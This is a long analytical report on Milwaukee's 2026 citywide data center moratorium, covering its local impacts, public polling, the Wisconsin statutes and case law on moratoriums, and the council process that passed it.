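Much less is known about air quality. Backup generators burn fuel close to the ground, sometimes near homes, and their effect depends on how many there are, what they burn and how often they run. No one in the Milwaukee debate gave a useful estimate of any of these. Fonseca said in October that planners were still examining noise and air quality for the permanent rules. Melody McCurtis of Metcalfe Park Community Bridges, a neighborhood group, had told the September hearing that the city should not approve development "when we don't know what the impact would be." Her argument is stronger for generator exhaust than for water, because the main facts about water are available.

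### Tax revenue and permanent jobs

Joel Roberts, a tech entrepreneur and doctoral student, told the September hearing that data centers would bring tax revenue and that the city already had several. "We're not morons," he said. "We can do this." WILL says the Microsoft campus will generate almost $20 million a year in property tax. It also cites a U.S. Chamber of Commerce estimate that building a data center can create more than 1,500 jobs over several years. WILL concedes that data centers create fewer permanent jobs, but says these are often skilled and well paid. It adds that data centers also buy security, maintenance and other services.

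Port Washington's mayor, Ted Neitzke IV, made a related argument that the project there would shift some of the tax burden from homeowners back to business. The city had lost manufacturers and depended too much on homeowners' property taxes, he argued, according to Wisconsin Public Radio. The same argument applies to Milwaukee, which has also lost plenty of manufacturing.

Madison's mayor, Satya Rhodes-Conway, doubts that the tax argument applies in a city where land is in demand. She acknowledged that data centers pay property tax, but said it was hard to imagine one as the "highest and best use of land," as quoted in Construction Owners' *Madison moves toward one year data center pause*. By her reasoning, a data center should be compared with whatever else might occupy the site. At Midtown the alternative was self-storage, which the city expected to bring in much less tax than computing.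 On land that a manufacturer or a housing developer wanted, the alternative could easily be the better use.

The benefit also depends on the size of the project. WILL's $20 million comes from a hyperscale campus, a kind of project Milwaukee's planners don't expect to see. A tax incremental district like Port Washington's can also delay the benefit. Boardman Clark notes a concern that an AI bust or obsolescence could leave data centers abandoned, adding to blight and possibly raising property taxes.

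Both sides took their most impressive numbers from hyperscale campuses. The sponsors' op-ed compared a campus's power use to an entire city's, and the opponents cited the tax payments of a campus with similar power needs. A mid-sized data center in Milwaukee would use a small fraction of that power and pay a small fraction of those taxes.

### Who lives near heavy industrial land

McCurtis also argued at the September hearing that allowing data centers on land already zoned for heavy industry would disproportionately affect Black and Brown residents because of where that land is.

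This was also a criticism of the draft rules, which Dimitrijevic had narrowed in July to allow data centers only on Industrial Heavy land. That change would keep data centers away from most homes but concentrate them near people who already live beside the city's most intensive industry. By October, Jannene reported, Dimitrijevic herself described the uneven spread of industrial land as a difficulty with that approach: "Not every district in the city is the same."

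McCurtis's claim is plausible, but no one in the public debate presented a count of who lives near the roughly 600 eligible sites, which could confirm it. The harm would also depend on the facility. A quiet data center with few generators might harm nearby residents less than a factory or a truck yard would.

Even so, this is a better argument for a pause than electricity bills or water. Passing the July draft quickly would have fixed where data centers could go before anyone had shown what that meant for the people nearby. Special use review would have given those residents a hearing on each project, but it would not have settled whether Industrial Heavy land was the right place for data centers.

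### Would a hyperscale campus fit in Milwaukee?

Some critics thought the moratorium addressed a nonexistent threat because nobody would build a hyperscale campus inside the city. Fonseca's view that Milwaukee has too little land supports this argument. Even Microsoft's site in Kenosha, much smaller than the one in Port Washington, covers around 240 acres, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Kenosha Residents Seek Pause On Microsoft Data Center Plan* (2026).

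But a data center can use a lot of power on a much smaller site. In Cleveland, another old industrial city on the Great Lakes, a developer proposed a 150-megawatt data center in the Slavic Village neighborhood. According to the permit application, it would use as much power as more than 100,000 homes. The proposal failed in May 2026, and Mayor Justin Bibb said hyperscale data centers "have no future" in dense neighborhoods, according to WYSU's *Cleveland officials take harder stance on hyperscale data centers* (2026). He complained that the developer had come at the last minute without talking to residents.

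The Midtown plan would put 10 megawatts in 19,000 square feet. At that density, a 150-megawatt facility would need about 285,000 square feet of floor, less than twice the size of the vacant Walmart. Outdoor coolers, generators and a substation would take up more land, but far less than 240 acres. WILL's own example of good siting is Colossus, a very large AI data center in Tennessee whose developer converted an abandoned factory.

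So the objection holds for a campus like Port Washington's, but a shortage of open land does not rule out a facility above 100 megawatts. The local grid's capacity to supply one may be the tighter limit. A facility of 10 to 50 megawatts remains more likely, and the old code had no rules for that either.

### Public opinion

Marquette Law School in Milwaukee has polled Wisconsin voters and national samples on whether the costs of data centers outweigh the benefits.

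| Survey | Who answered | Costs outweigh benefits |
|---|---|---|
| October 15–22, 2025 | 846 Wisconsin registered voters | 55% |
| January 2026 | U.S. adults | 62% |
| February 2026 | Wisconsin registered voters | 70% |
| March 2026 | 850 Wisconsin registered voters | 69% |
| April 8–16, 2026 | 982 U.S. adults | 69% |
| July 2026 | Wisconsin registered voters | 76% |

In October 2025, Wisconsin Democrats and Republicans held nearly the same views on data centers, according to The Center Square's *Wisconsin voters believe data center costs not worth the benefit* (2025). By February, the share of Democrats who said the costs outweighed the benefits had risen from 56% to 85%, while the Republican share stayed at about 55%, according to Marquette University's *Insight from the Marquette Law School Poll goes beyond election contests* (2026). Charles Franklin, the poll's director, called this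 one of the most sudden shifts in the poll's 14 years. Wisconsin Public Radio (2026) reported that majorities of both parties, and of every age and income group, were also skeptical in the April national survey.

The Daily Reporter (2026) notes that the question's wording changed between October and July, so part of the 21-point increase may come from the new wording. However, the 15-point rise had already appeared by February, and July's 76% to 22% split is wide under any wording.

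WILL writes that polling shows two-thirds of Wisconsin residents are "unsure" whether a data center can bring value to a community. But in Marquette's February poll, 70% thought the costs were greater than the benefits and 29% thought the benefits were greater, which leaves almost nobody undecided.

These surveys covered the state or the country and did not measure support for Milwaukee's moratorium. Someone who thinks data centers do more harm than good might still prefer strict rules to a pause. But the surveys do help explain why so few council members resisted a proposal that business groups opposed.

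### The cost of waiting

A pause also has drawbacks, even if it ends on time. Wade Goodsell of Wisconsin Manufacturers & Commerce, the state's main business lobby, told WisPolitics that communities must choose "red tape or red carpet," and that businesses see a moratorium as a choice of red tape. Patrick Miles, who chairs the Dane County Board, answered that 18 months of study was reasonable and that pressure for quick decisions made people distrust the projects.

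The industry was less hostile to a pause than Goodsell was. Tricia Braun of the Wisconsin Data Center Coalition said she was not a fan of moratoriums, but that a city taking time to work out what size and type it wanted was "not a terrible thing." If developers can accept a pause that produces clear rules, the damage to a city's reputation is probably modest. Milwaukee's moratorium also let them seek approval for a specific site. With the Midtown computing plan gone, the main economic risk was losing a mid-sized project that might have been proposed during the year.

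Opponents also had reason to worry that a pause could lead to a ban. Groton, Connecticut, passed a one-year moratorium on data centers larger than 5,000 square feet and later banned those above 12,500, according to the AI Now Institute's *Enact a Temporary Pause on New Data Center Developments (Moratoriums)*. The institute, which favors moratoriums, presents Groton as a strong example. The Midtown facility, at 19,000 square feet, would have exceeded both limits.

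## Finding a lawful form for the moratorium

In early 2023, a Common Council halt on new vape shops took effect less than four weeks after a committee debated it. In 2026, the city's lawyers advised against using the same method for data centers and recommended a slower one that could not produce a vote before October.

### The 2023 vape shop moratorium

The vape proposal called for the city to stop issuing occupancy permits to shops selling electronic cigarettes. An occupancy permit is one of the last approvals a business needs before it opens. At a committee hearing on January 31, 2023, Deputy City Attorney Todd Farris said courts had upheld moratoriums that were limited in length and scope (Jannene, 2023, *City Seeks To Limit New Vape Shops*). Some council members still had doubts, so Farris and the city attorney at the time, Tearman Spencer, wrote a formal opinion basing the moratorium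 on the city's "police powers," its general authority to protect residents' health, safety and welfare.

The council unanimously passed the vape shop moratorium on February 7. A version introduced on the council floor that day, which the council adopted, exempted stores where vape products made up 10% or less of the floor space or sales, according to *Council Approves Vape Shop Moratorium* (Jannene, 2023). The mayor signed it on February 15, and it ran from February 25 to August 1. The council had used a similar moratorium on cash-for-gold stores in 2010.

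Accounts of the vape moratorium mention no City Plan Commission hearing, and the week between the committee and the council left little time for one. Jannene later called the measure a zoning moratorium, but the lawyers' opinion relied on police powers. A police-power ordinance can pass like any other, without the set procedure and public hearing that a zoning change requires.

Boardman Clark advises municipalities that license data centers under their police powers to draft carefully so that a court does not treat the license as zoning. The firm recommends following *Zwiefelhofer v. Town of Cooks Valley*, in which the court found that a town's mining license was not a zoning ordinance, but says a licensing ordinance that prohibited data centers outright would count as zoning. By that reasoning, a complete halt on new data centers also resembles zoning, and a court might strike it down if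 the council had skipped the zoning procedure. This is plausibly the risk Milwaukee's lawyers saw, but they have not confirmed it publicly.

### The City Attorney's advice

City Attorney Evan Goyke had advised that the council could not impose a moratorium. In June, Chambers attributed that advice to changes in case law, Jannene reported. By July 24, the reported advice was narrower. Urban Milwaukee wrote that the changes made the 2023 approach vulnerable to a legal challenge, so the council would have to pass the data center moratorium through the zoning process.

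These could be two accounts of the same advice. Chambers was relaying a lawyer's opinion during a six-hour hearing, and a warning about one kind of moratorium could easily have turned into a warning about all of them. Or Goyke's office may have reconsidered in July. Dimitrijevic told her colleagues only that "legal feedback" had left her no choice but to pursue the moratorium and the permanent regulations together.

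Neither report names the case that changed the law. The change presumably came after February 2023, when the previous city attorney approved the vape moratorium. Without knowing the case, another Wisconsin city can't tell whether the problem was the use of police powers, the missing hearing or something else. The safest course is to hold a hearing. Milwaukee's zoning committee put off its July 28 vote so that one could be held, according to CBS 58's *Milwaukee Common Council committee postpones vote on proposed data center moratorium*.

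### What the courts had said about moratoriums

Wisconsin cities need authority from state law to act, and until 2012 state law gave little guidance on moratoriums. Brian Ohm, a land use professor, reviewed this history in slides for the Wisconsin Towns Association's *Exploring Local Moratoria in Wisconsin* (2020). One older provision, section 62.23(7)(da), lets a city that has no zoning ordinance freeze land uses for up to two years without consulting its plan commission. Milwaukee has a zoning ordinance, so the provision does not apply to it.

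For places that already had land use rules, Ohm cites three decisions:

- In *Lake Bluff Housing Partners v. City of South Milwaukee* (1995), the city had stopped building permits for a single property by passing a resolution. The court questioned whether this was legal but accepted it for the purposes of the case. Ohm reads the decision as implying that a moratorium is valid if the city passes it as an ordinance.
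- In *Lake City Corp. v. City of Mequon* (1996), the Court of Appeals left open whether a city with zoning could adopt a moratorium. It said that all cities arguably had an implied power to do so.
- In *Wisconsin Realtors Association v. Town of West Point* (2008), the Court of Appeals upheld a town-wide halt on dividing land, based on the general wording of the state's subdivision law.

The realtors lost that case but later persuaded the legislature to pass 2011 Wisconsin Act 144, which created section 66.1002. The law expressly allowed municipalities to impose one kind of moratorium. Its conditions were strict, perhaps because the realtors who backed the bill had sued to stop a moratorium.

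A landowner might also argue that a moratorium takes property without compensation. That argument looks weak against a one-year halt on a single use. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court held that moratoriums blocking virtually all development for 32 months did not automatically require compensation, though courts still weigh the facts of each case.

### The statutory development moratorium

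Section 66.1002 defines a development moratorium as a halt on rezoning land or on approving subdivisions and other land divisions. Under the text in the Wisconsin Legislature's *Development moratoria*, a city has to take these steps:

1. It must have a comprehensive plan, the long-range document that guides its land use, or be preparing one. A city preparing a significant amendment because conditions have changed substantially also qualifies.
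2. It must obtain a written expert report saying that a moratorium is justified. If the city's reason is a shortage or overburdening of public facilities, the author must be a registered engineer. If the reason is a significant threat to public health or safety, the author can be an engineer, a physician or a registered nurse.
3. The council must adopt a resolution stating that the moratorium is needed for that reason.
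4. The city must publish a notice at least 30 days before a public hearing. The notice has to summarize the ordinance, name an official to contact and explain how to see a copy.
5. The ordinance must describe the problem, the action the city will take to solve it, the area covered and the length of the moratorium, with reasons for that length. It must also exempt any request that would have little or no effect on the problem.
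6. The moratorium can last only as long as the city needs to address the problem, up to 12 months. The council can extend it once, by up to 6 months, if it finds the extra time necessary.

The moratorium then applies to rezoning and land division requests that the city receives on or after its effective date.

Milwaukee could have had difficulty with the expert report. One nurse's signature is enough, but the report must describe the threat as significant, and no one in the local debate had produced useful figures on generator exhaust. The electric grid might have been a stronger reason, but the section does not define "public facilities," so it is unclear whether the term would cover a grid owned by a private utility such as We Energies.

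A bigger problem is that a statutory development moratorium would not have stopped the projects Milwaukee was most worried about, data centers that could open under an existing zoning category. Such projects need no rezoning and often no land division, and Ohm notes that the section does not cover building permits or any zoning amendments except rezonings. The moratorium would instead have blocked site-specific rezonings, which already come with public hearings and a council vote.

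### An ordinary zoning amendment

A city can instead amend its zoning code under section 62.23(7), the general zoning law for cities, to define data centers and bar permits for them until a certain date. This requires review by the plan commission and a public hearing, but no expert report. Boardman Clark treats zoning moratoriums and section 66.1002 as separate tools, and mentions the limit of 12 months plus 6 only for section 66.1002.

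The notice rules also differ. Another Wisconsin city's code, reproduced in Zoneomics' *Amendments*, requires a "Class 2" notice for zoning changes. The city publishes it twice, in consecutive weeks, with the second at least seven days before the hearing. Section 66.1002 requires only one publication, but much earlier.

The council can still change the amendment after the hearing, but *Ordinance Updates*, a UW–Madison Extension guide for local governments, advises holding another hearing if the changes are substantial. Rewriting a zoning moratorium on the council floor, as Milwaukee did with the vape ordinance in 2023, is therefore risky, and a city should settle the exemptions before it publishes the hearing notice.

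The guide also clarifies the mayor's role. If the mayor vetoes a zoning amendment, the council needs a two-thirds vote to adopt it.

### Which route Milwaukee took

News reports on the moratorium do not cite the statute that authorizes it, so its legal basis has to be inferred from the ordinance's terms and the city's procedure.

| | Statutory development moratorium | Zoning amendment | Milwaukee |
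|---|---|---|---|
| What it can stop | Rezonings and land divisions | Uses regulated by the zoning code | Applications to build, expand, convert or occupy a data center |
| Site-specific rezoning | Blocked | Can stay open | Stays open |
| Notice | At least 30 days before the hearing | Typically two weekly notices, the last at least 7 days before | Planned for 17 and 10 days before |
| Expert report | Required | Not required | None reported |
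| Length | Up to 12 months, plus up to 6 | No fixed limit in Boardman Clark's account | One year; staff cited a possible 6 more months |

The notice dates are the best evidence that Milwaukee used an ordinary zoning amendment. The city planned to publish notices on September 11 and 18 for the September 28 hearing. The first was 13 days too late for the 30-day deadline in section 66.1002, while the two dates fit the usual schedule for a zoning change. These were planned dates, and the city could have published an earlier notice that nobody reported. But *Milwaukee's Data Center Moratorium Heads To First Public Hearing* (Jannene, 2026) reports that the Zoning Code Technical Committee had endorsed the moratorium on August 10. The city therefore had almost three weeks to meet the deadline, and the published schedule included no notice in that period.

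The ordinance's scope also suggests a zoning amendment. Section 66.1002 covers site-specific rezoning but not permits, and the ordinance stops permits while leaving site-specific rezoning open. The ordinance's stated reasons are weaker evidence of its form. Jannene reported that they include demands on energy and water infrastructure and public health and safety. These resemble the two reasons that section 66.1002 allows, but cities often give similar reasons for zoning rules.

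However, Jannene reported that Fonseca told the zoning committee on October 6 that state law would allow a six-month extension if "absolutely necessary." Those terms match section 66.1002. The city may have copied the section's time limits as a precaution, staff may have assumed that the limits applied to every moratorium, or the ordinance may cite both laws.

Sheboygan used a similar combination. Its draft cited section 62.23(7)(am), part of the general zoning law, according to FOX6's *Sheboygan data center moratorium considered; what you need to know*. The draft halted zoning and building permits for data centers above 10,000 square feet, according to the City of Sheboygan's *Temporary Data Center Development Moratorium* (2026). The Business News reported that the version that passed lasts 12 months, with an option for 6 more. A six-month extension is therefore weak evidence that a city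 used section 66.1002.

The moratorium's legal form will matter if Milwaukee needs more time in October 2027. If the moratorium is a zoning amendment, the safest way to extend it is to pass another amendment, with a new notice and hearing. The first took nine weeks from the technical committee to the final vote, and the council recesses in August, so the city would need to start by early August. If the city relied on section 66.1002 instead, a developer could point out that the original moratorium does not seem to have met the section's conditions.

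A developer could also challenge the moratorium now by arguing that section 66.1002 is the only way for a city with zoning to impose one. On this view, the legislature would not have required an expert report and 30 days' notice if a city could avoid both by amending its zoning code. The realtors made a similar argument in the West Point case, saying that a moratorium under the subdivision law would make the interim zoning law meaningless, but the Court of Appeals disagreed. That helps Milwaukee, but the court ruled before section 66.1002 existed.

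Milwaukee probably has the better argument. The section's definition covers only rezonings and land divisions, and the city's moratorium restricts neither. Boardman Clark also believes that cities can use zoning to ban data centers permanently, and if that is right, they should be able to ban them for a year. But neither the firm nor Ohm cites a court decision on a zoning moratorium passed since section 66.1002 took effect.

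The ordinance also follows most of Ohm's practical advice. He recommends passing an ordinance rather than a resolution, using the time to write new rules, keeping the moratorium short and considering an exception procedure. He also advises limiting a moratorium to the areas that need it, but Milwaukee's covers the whole city. The city can defend that choice because the missing definition affected every zoning district.

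### How counties got around a state ban

A stricter rule applies to Wisconsin counties, which a 2015 law expressly prohibits from enacting a "development moratorium" as section 66.1002 defines it. Patrick Miles, the Dane County Board chair, wanted a county-wide moratorium on data centers in fall 2025 but dropped the idea after county lawyers told him about the ban, according to Isthmus, a Madison newspaper.

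Manitowoc County passed a moratorium anyway in April 2026. Its resolution states that it should not be construed as a development moratorium. Richard Loeza, an analyst at the state's Legislative Reference Bureau, told the radio station WIXX that counties can adopt any other kind of moratorium. Ohm made the same point in his slides six years earlier.

Miles then asked Dane County's lawyers to reconsider, using Manitowoc's wording, and this time they saw a way to impose a moratorium. He introduced one on May 22, and three days later a county committee approved a version limited to permits for hyperscale data centers. The county board later passed an 18-month pause. It covers most of the county's towns, but not its cities, its villages, or the six towns that have left county zoning. The length suggests that the county considers section 66.1002 irrelevant, since a city using that section could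 get 18 months only by extending an initial 12-month moratorium.

By summer 2026, Door, Green, Jefferson, Monroe, Oneida, Shawano and Winnebago counties also had moratoriums, according to Boardman Clark's *Wisconsin’s Local Government Response to Hyper Scale Data Centers* (2026). Their adoption doesn't show that they are legal, and WIXX reported that it was unclear how a court would classify a data center moratorium. Shae Sortwell, a state representative who also serves on the Manitowoc County Board, said the county's lawyer expected it to hold up, "presuming that anyone would actually pursue it."

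A disclaimer that a measure is not a development moratorium probably carries little weight by itself. A court would be more likely to look at what the measure stops. A county that still accepts rezoning requests and refuses only other permits has a good argument that its measure is not a development moratorium, but the disclaimer may not be enough if the county refuses rezonings too.

If Milwaukee's moratorium is a zoning amendment, it relies on the same narrow definition of "development moratorium." If a court decided that the term includes a halt on permits, the counties would have violated an outright ban. Milwaukee has the power to enact a development moratorium, but it would apparently have done so without the required notice and expert report.

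### Vested rights

The zoning route gave developers more time to apply before the moratorium took effect. Ohm describes a "race of diligence," in which owners who hear about a coming rule hurry to file under the old one. About 11 weeks passed between Urban Milwaukee's July 24 report on the moratorium and the council's vote. Jannene's reports on the September and October meetings mention no developer who applied during that time.

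Under the *Lake Bluff* decision, applying for a building permit gives a developer a vested right only if the application fully complies with the zoning and building codes in force at the time.

A 2013 law, now section 66.10015, added broader protection. Under the current text, a city must judge an application only by the rules in effect on the day the city receives it, unless the applicant agrees otherwise. This covers building, zoning, driveway and stormwater permits, among others. If a project needs several approvals and the developer describes its full scope in the first application, the rules in effect when the city receives that application apply to all of them. A developer might therefore lock in the old code by applying for a fairly minor permit, as long as it was the first one the project required.

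An incomplete application can also temporarily keep a project under the rules in force when it was filed. The application can expire because of its defects only if the city sends written notice of them within 10 working days, and no sooner than 60 days after filing. Before a moratorium takes effect, staff should therefore check each new filing promptly and record the date it arrived.

This had already happened in Milwaukee with vape shops. Jouda Jaber applied for an occupancy permit for a shop on E. Ogden Avenue in September 2022, five months before the vape shop moratorium. The city still had not issued the permit when the moratorium was about to begin, but the shop was expected to open anyway, according to Urban Milwaukee's *New Vape Shop Will Beat City’s Ban*. Erica Roberts, who then headed the Department of Neighborhood Services, had warned the council about businesses with pending applications.

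### The vote for a down zoning

The simple-majority rule for most zoning amendments took effect in January 2025. A down zoning needs the votes of two-thirds of the members-elect, meaning everyone currently holding a seat, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against. If the owner of the affected land requests the change or agrees to it, a simple majority of the members-elect is enough. That exception is of little use for a city-wide moratorium, which affects thousands of owners.

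Milwaukee's moratorium may not have been a down zoning, since the old code did not list data centers as a permitted use anywhere. But a developer could argue that the code allowed them under another name and that the moratorium took that use away, so a council that expects a close vote should plan on needing a two-thirds majority.

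## Passing the ordinance, July to October 2026

On Friday, July 24, Dimitrijevic announced that she would seek a citywide moratorium and gave a date for its passage. The Common Council passed it on that date, a little over eleven weeks later. The permanent regulations were supposed to follow the same schedule but fell behind.

### The July 24 announcement

The permanent regulations had just come off the City Plan Commission's agenda. Dimitrijevic told Urban Milwaukee that she wanted to "get ahead of a market that's moving way faster than we can react." She compared data centers with vape shops, short-term rentals and shared scooters, which the city had tried to regulate only after they spread.

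In an email to her colleagues, she called the moratorium and the regulations "two complementary pieces of legislation" and said she intended the moratorium to end when the council adopted the regulations. In the interview, she described the moratorium as a backup and conceded that both might reach the council at about the same time, in which case the moratorium would have little effect. But the council, the commission or the mayor could still ask for changes to the regulations and delay them again.

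The moratorium had to go through the same bodies as the regulations and could have stalled too, but it was much simpler. It only had to define a data center and impose a halt, while the regulations also had to set rules on sizes, districts, cooling, noise and hiring. In July, Dimitrijevic thought the regulations were "90% there", which now looks optimistic. They still had not had a public hearing when the commission took up the moratorium in late September, so she did need it as a backup.

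| Step | Timetable given on July 24 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning committee | July 28, discussion only | Postponed its vote on July 28 |
| Zoning Code Technical Committee | During the August recess | Endorsed the moratorium on August 10 |
| Legal notices | September 11 and 18 | No reported change to the dates |
| City Plan Commission hearing | September 28 | Endorsed it unanimously on September 28 |
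| Zoning committee | October 6 | Endorsed it unanimously on October 6 |
| Common Council | October 13 | Passed it 13-0 on October 13 |

### The postponed vote of July 28

The zoning committee delayed its vote because state law required a public hearing. CBS 58 reported that the push was "now on hold," but this overstated the setback, since Dimitrijevic had said four days earlier that she did not expect the committee to act. She said "We just can't keep not doing anything for months" and wanted the meeting to show residents that work was under way.

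She had also expected the committee to discuss the permanent regulations. But the City of Milwaukee's *Zoning, Neighborhoods & Development Committee Meeting Agenda* (2026) lists the moratorium as the last of 17 items and does not include the regulations.

The hearing requirement delayed the moratorium. The City of Milwaukee's *2026 Common Council Calendar* (2025) shows a council meeting on July 31, the last before the August recess. If the council could have skipped the hearing, as it apparently did for vape shops in 2023, it might have passed the moratorium at that meeting, three days after the committee met. Instead, it took another ten and a half weeks.

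CBS 58 said the hearing could come as early as August. The City Plan Commission did meet on August 17, according to the City of Milwaukee's *CPC Minutes 08.17.26* (2026). To hold the hearing then, the city would have had to publish the first of the usual two weekly notices by about August 3, a week before the technical committee reviewed the text. If that review had led to a substantial change, the city might have needed to start the notices again, as it had just had to do with the permanent regulations. An August hearing could have moved the council vote up by three weeks at most, to September 22, which was probably not worth the risk of repeating the notices.

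### Technical review and public notice

The City of Milwaukee's *Zoning Code Technical Committee Meeting Agenda* (2026) lists the moratorium as the only item for the committee's August 10 meeting. The City Attorney's Office, which had advised against a moratorium in June, holds one of the committee's four seats, so the committee's endorsement suggests that the lawyers could accept the zoning route, though it would not bind a judge.

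The next step was publishing the notices. The second was planned for September 18, ten days before the hearing. If Milwaukee had to give the seven days' notice typical in Wisconsin, it had three days to spare. A newspaper's mistake could have pushed the hearing to the commission's October meeting.

### The commission hearing of September 28

The City Plan Commission spent nearly two hours discussing the moratorium's legal limits and hearing testimony from both sides, then endorsed it unanimously, according to Jannene, who did not give a vote count. Miston (2026), in *Milwaukee City Plan Commission approves data center moratorium*, also described lengthy public comment before the commission acted.

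Several supporters of the moratorium, including Stacy Smiter and Mabel Lamb, had also opposed the Midtown Walmart plan. Because of the June dispute, the moratorium had support from residents who already knew the subject and were used to testifying. The two business groups that opposed the moratorium did so by letter.

In June the same commissioners had met for seven hours and then postponed a decision on Midtown. The moratorium was easier for them because their vote was only advisory, no housing project depended on it, and both the planning staff and the mayor wanted the moratorium to pass.

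### The October votes

The zoning committee endorsed the moratorium without opposition on October 6. It did not consider an exemption for the Forest County Potawatomi Community that had been pending in September. Adding one at that stage could have raised the question of whether another public hearing was needed.

A week later, the full council passed the ordinance 13-0, with Bauman and Alderwoman JoCasta Zamarripa excused. Dimitrijevic thanked David Gelting of the Legislative Reference Bureau, who she said had "made himself an expert on the issue." She told her colleagues that the council was committed to finding the right rules, Jannene reported. Alderman Alex Brower, a cosponsor, said the council was sending "a message to the tech barons" and that "the revolt against AI is happening."

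Council President José G. Pérez had earlier urged planners to weigh the possible financial benefits of data centers along with their costs. He must also have voted yes, since only two of the 15 members were absent and nobody voted no. Brower and Pérez could both support a pause without agreeing on what should follow it, so the unanimous vote is weak evidence of how the council will divide over the permanent rules.

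### How the sponsors grew from four to seven

The moratorium had four sponsors in July (Dimitrijevic, Brower, Stamper and Bauman), while the permanent regulations had eight. Some members may have declined to sponsor the moratorium because of the doubts about whether it was legal, or because they preferred to go straight to permanent rules.

The list of sponsors had not changed by September 17, when Jannene reported on the coming hearing. Sharlen Moore joined between then and October 6. At that day's committee meeting, Peter Burgelis and DiAndre Jackson also asked to join, according to Jannene, bringing the number of sponsors to seven. With Jackson's request, sponsors made up three of the zoning committee's five members: Jackson, Bauman (the chair) and Stamper (the vice-chair).

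All seven had also sponsored the permanent regulations. Mark Chambers was the only sponsor of the regulations who had not signed on to the moratorium. He had backed the Midtown computing facility and told the June hearing that the city could not impose a moratorium, but he too must have voted for it on October 13.

The council passed the moratorium 13-0, with six votes from known sponsors and seven from members who had not sponsored it. Bauman, another sponsor, was absent. If the ordinance counted as a down zoning, it needed ten votes and could have lost no more than three of the 13.

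### The mayor and the effective date

Mayor Johnson and his administration already supported the moratorium at the September hearing, and a spokesperson confirmed his position on the day of the council vote. Jannene's report on the vote does not give dates for the mayor's signature or the start of the moratorium.

The mayor signed the 2023 vape shop moratorium eight days after the council vote, and it took effect ten days after that. On roughly the same schedule, the data center moratorium would have taken effect around October 31, 2026.

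The ordinance's exact effective date matters for applications the city received in the second half of October, because a developer who filed after the vote but before that date would have a good argument for using the old code. It may also affect when the moratorium ends. Jannene described the one-year limit as running from "passage," which could put the end at October 13, 2027, but it could fall a few weeks later if the year runs from the effective date. Developers and city staff can check the published ordinance before relying on either date.

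### Where the process could have stalled

The last three steps took 15 days, and the schedule left no time for a second attempt at any of them. The commission's next meeting after September 28 was on October 19, according to the City of Milwaukee's *City Plan Commission* page. If the commission had postponed its decision until then, the zoning committee could have acted on October 27 and the council on November 4, about three weeks late.

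A second delay would have been longer because the commission canceled its November 9 meeting. The commission would not have taken up the moratorium until November 30, and the council could not have voted on it until December 15.

A delay was probably most likely at the commission. Its members had held a file in June when they were unsure, and unlike the technical committee, they had no deadline for their report. A council member with doubts could have asked to send the ordinance back to the zoning committee, which would also have delayed it until November 4.

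But the city lost far more time before July than it risked losing afterward. Dimitrijevic introduced the pause on March 3, and it went almost five months without action. The process then took eleven weeks from the committee's postponed vote to final passage, including the August recess. If the city had started that process in March, the council could plausibly have voted by late May. That would still have been too late to cover the Midtown plan, which AFS filed in April, but it would have stopped other developers from filing under the old code before the summer.

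### What a developer could have filed

The July 24 article gave developers the planned date of the vote. Anyone who wanted to build under the old code knew they had about eleven weeks, or perhaps fourteen if the moratorium took effect at the end of October. A developer had several options:

- A company with a lease in an office building could have applied for a building permit to convert a few floors, as a developer in Chicago has proposed. City staff would have had to accept an existing category, such as general office, for the use.
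- The owner of an existing data center could have applied to expand it.
- A developer planning a new building could have locked in the old code by describing the whole project in its first permit application.

There was no need to hurry with a request for a detailed planned development, because the moratorium leaves that route open.

Eleven weeks is probably enough time to prepare an application for work inside an existing building, if the developer already has the space and an engineer. It is much less likely to be enough for a developer who still has to find land and a power supply. Owners of existing data centers and landlords with vacant offices were therefore best placed to use the gap, and they could have added a fair amount of computing without building a new campus.

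There is no public sign that anyone did. The first project known to test the moratorium, from the Forest County Potawatomi Community, made the news on November 9, almost four weeks after the vote. This is only moderate evidence, because reporters rarely cover routine permit applications. The city's permit records for July through October would be a better check, especially any application that describes a larger project than the permit covers.

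Dimitrijevic had been publicly seeking data center rules since December and had introduced the pause in March, so developers who followed Milwaukee politics already had months of warning. The announcement in the July article mainly added a deadline, which made it less likely to cause the rush she was trying to prevent.

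## What the moratorium stops and what it allows

Until the moratorium ends, no city department, board, commission, agency or officer may accept or process a new application to construct, enlarge, expand, convert or occupy a data center, Jannene reported in September. He was describing the version on its way to the City Plan Commission. His October reports agree with it on the definition of a data center and on how the moratorium ends, but it would be safer to read the final text of file 251924 before spending money.

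The moratorium bars staff from both accepting and processing applications. If it barred only processing, developers could file during the year and argue later that the permanent regulations came too late to cover their projects.

### What counts as a data center

The definition, as Jannene gave it in September, covers facilities whose main purpose is to run, or give access to, equipment that "transmits" information, including phone calls and internet traffic. Supporting equipment counts as part of the data center, so an operator would struggle to present new generators as a separate project.

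The word "transmits" in the definition could be disputed. A facility that trains AI models mainly processes data, and AFS called its Midtown facility "computational research." A similar applicant could argue that its computers perform calculations but transmit very little data. The argument would probably fail, since outside tenants have to reach the computers over a network. The City of Sheboygan's *Ordinance 1-26-27* (2026), the May draft of that city's moratorium, avoids the problem by including data storage and processing in its definition.

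Read literally, Milwaukee's wording also covers buildings that few people would call data centers, such as a telephone exchange or a cable company's equipment building. The old code already had a category for such facilities, and staff may keep using it, but the reports on the ordinance don't explain which category takes precedence.

### What existing data centers can still do

Fonseca told the zoning committee that existing data centers could keep operating but could not expand without the necessary zoning approvals, Jannene reported. Much ordinary work falls between operating and expanding. Sheboygan's draft exempts routine maintenance and repairs that "do not increase operational capacity," but the reports on Milwaukee's ordinance mention no such clause. Replacing a worn-out cooler presumably remains legal because it doesn't expand the data center. Whether the city could issue a permit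 for an additional generator is less clear, because the definition treats generators as part of the data center.

An operator could also add a lot of computing without enlarging its building by replacing old servers with AI processors. Power use and heat could rise several times over. If the change required new electrical or cooling permits, staff would have to decide whether the work "expands" the data center. Sheboygan's test of operational capacity suits that decision better than a test based on construction.

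The ban on applications to "occupy" a data center affects existing buildings. If a new company needed an occupancy permit to take over one of the small data centers downtown, the moratorium would appear to block the permit, even if the company changed nothing about the building.

### The exceptions for server rooms and planned developments

One exception is for server rooms and other data facilities that support another principal use on the same property. The other is for planned developments. In September, Jannene wrote that it covered properties governed by planned development districts, but in October he reported Fonseca's explanation that a developer could still ask for a new detailed planned development.

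The exception probably has to cover both the council's approval of a planned development and the property itself. After the approval, the developer still needs building and occupancy permits, which staff could not process if the moratorium still applied to the property.

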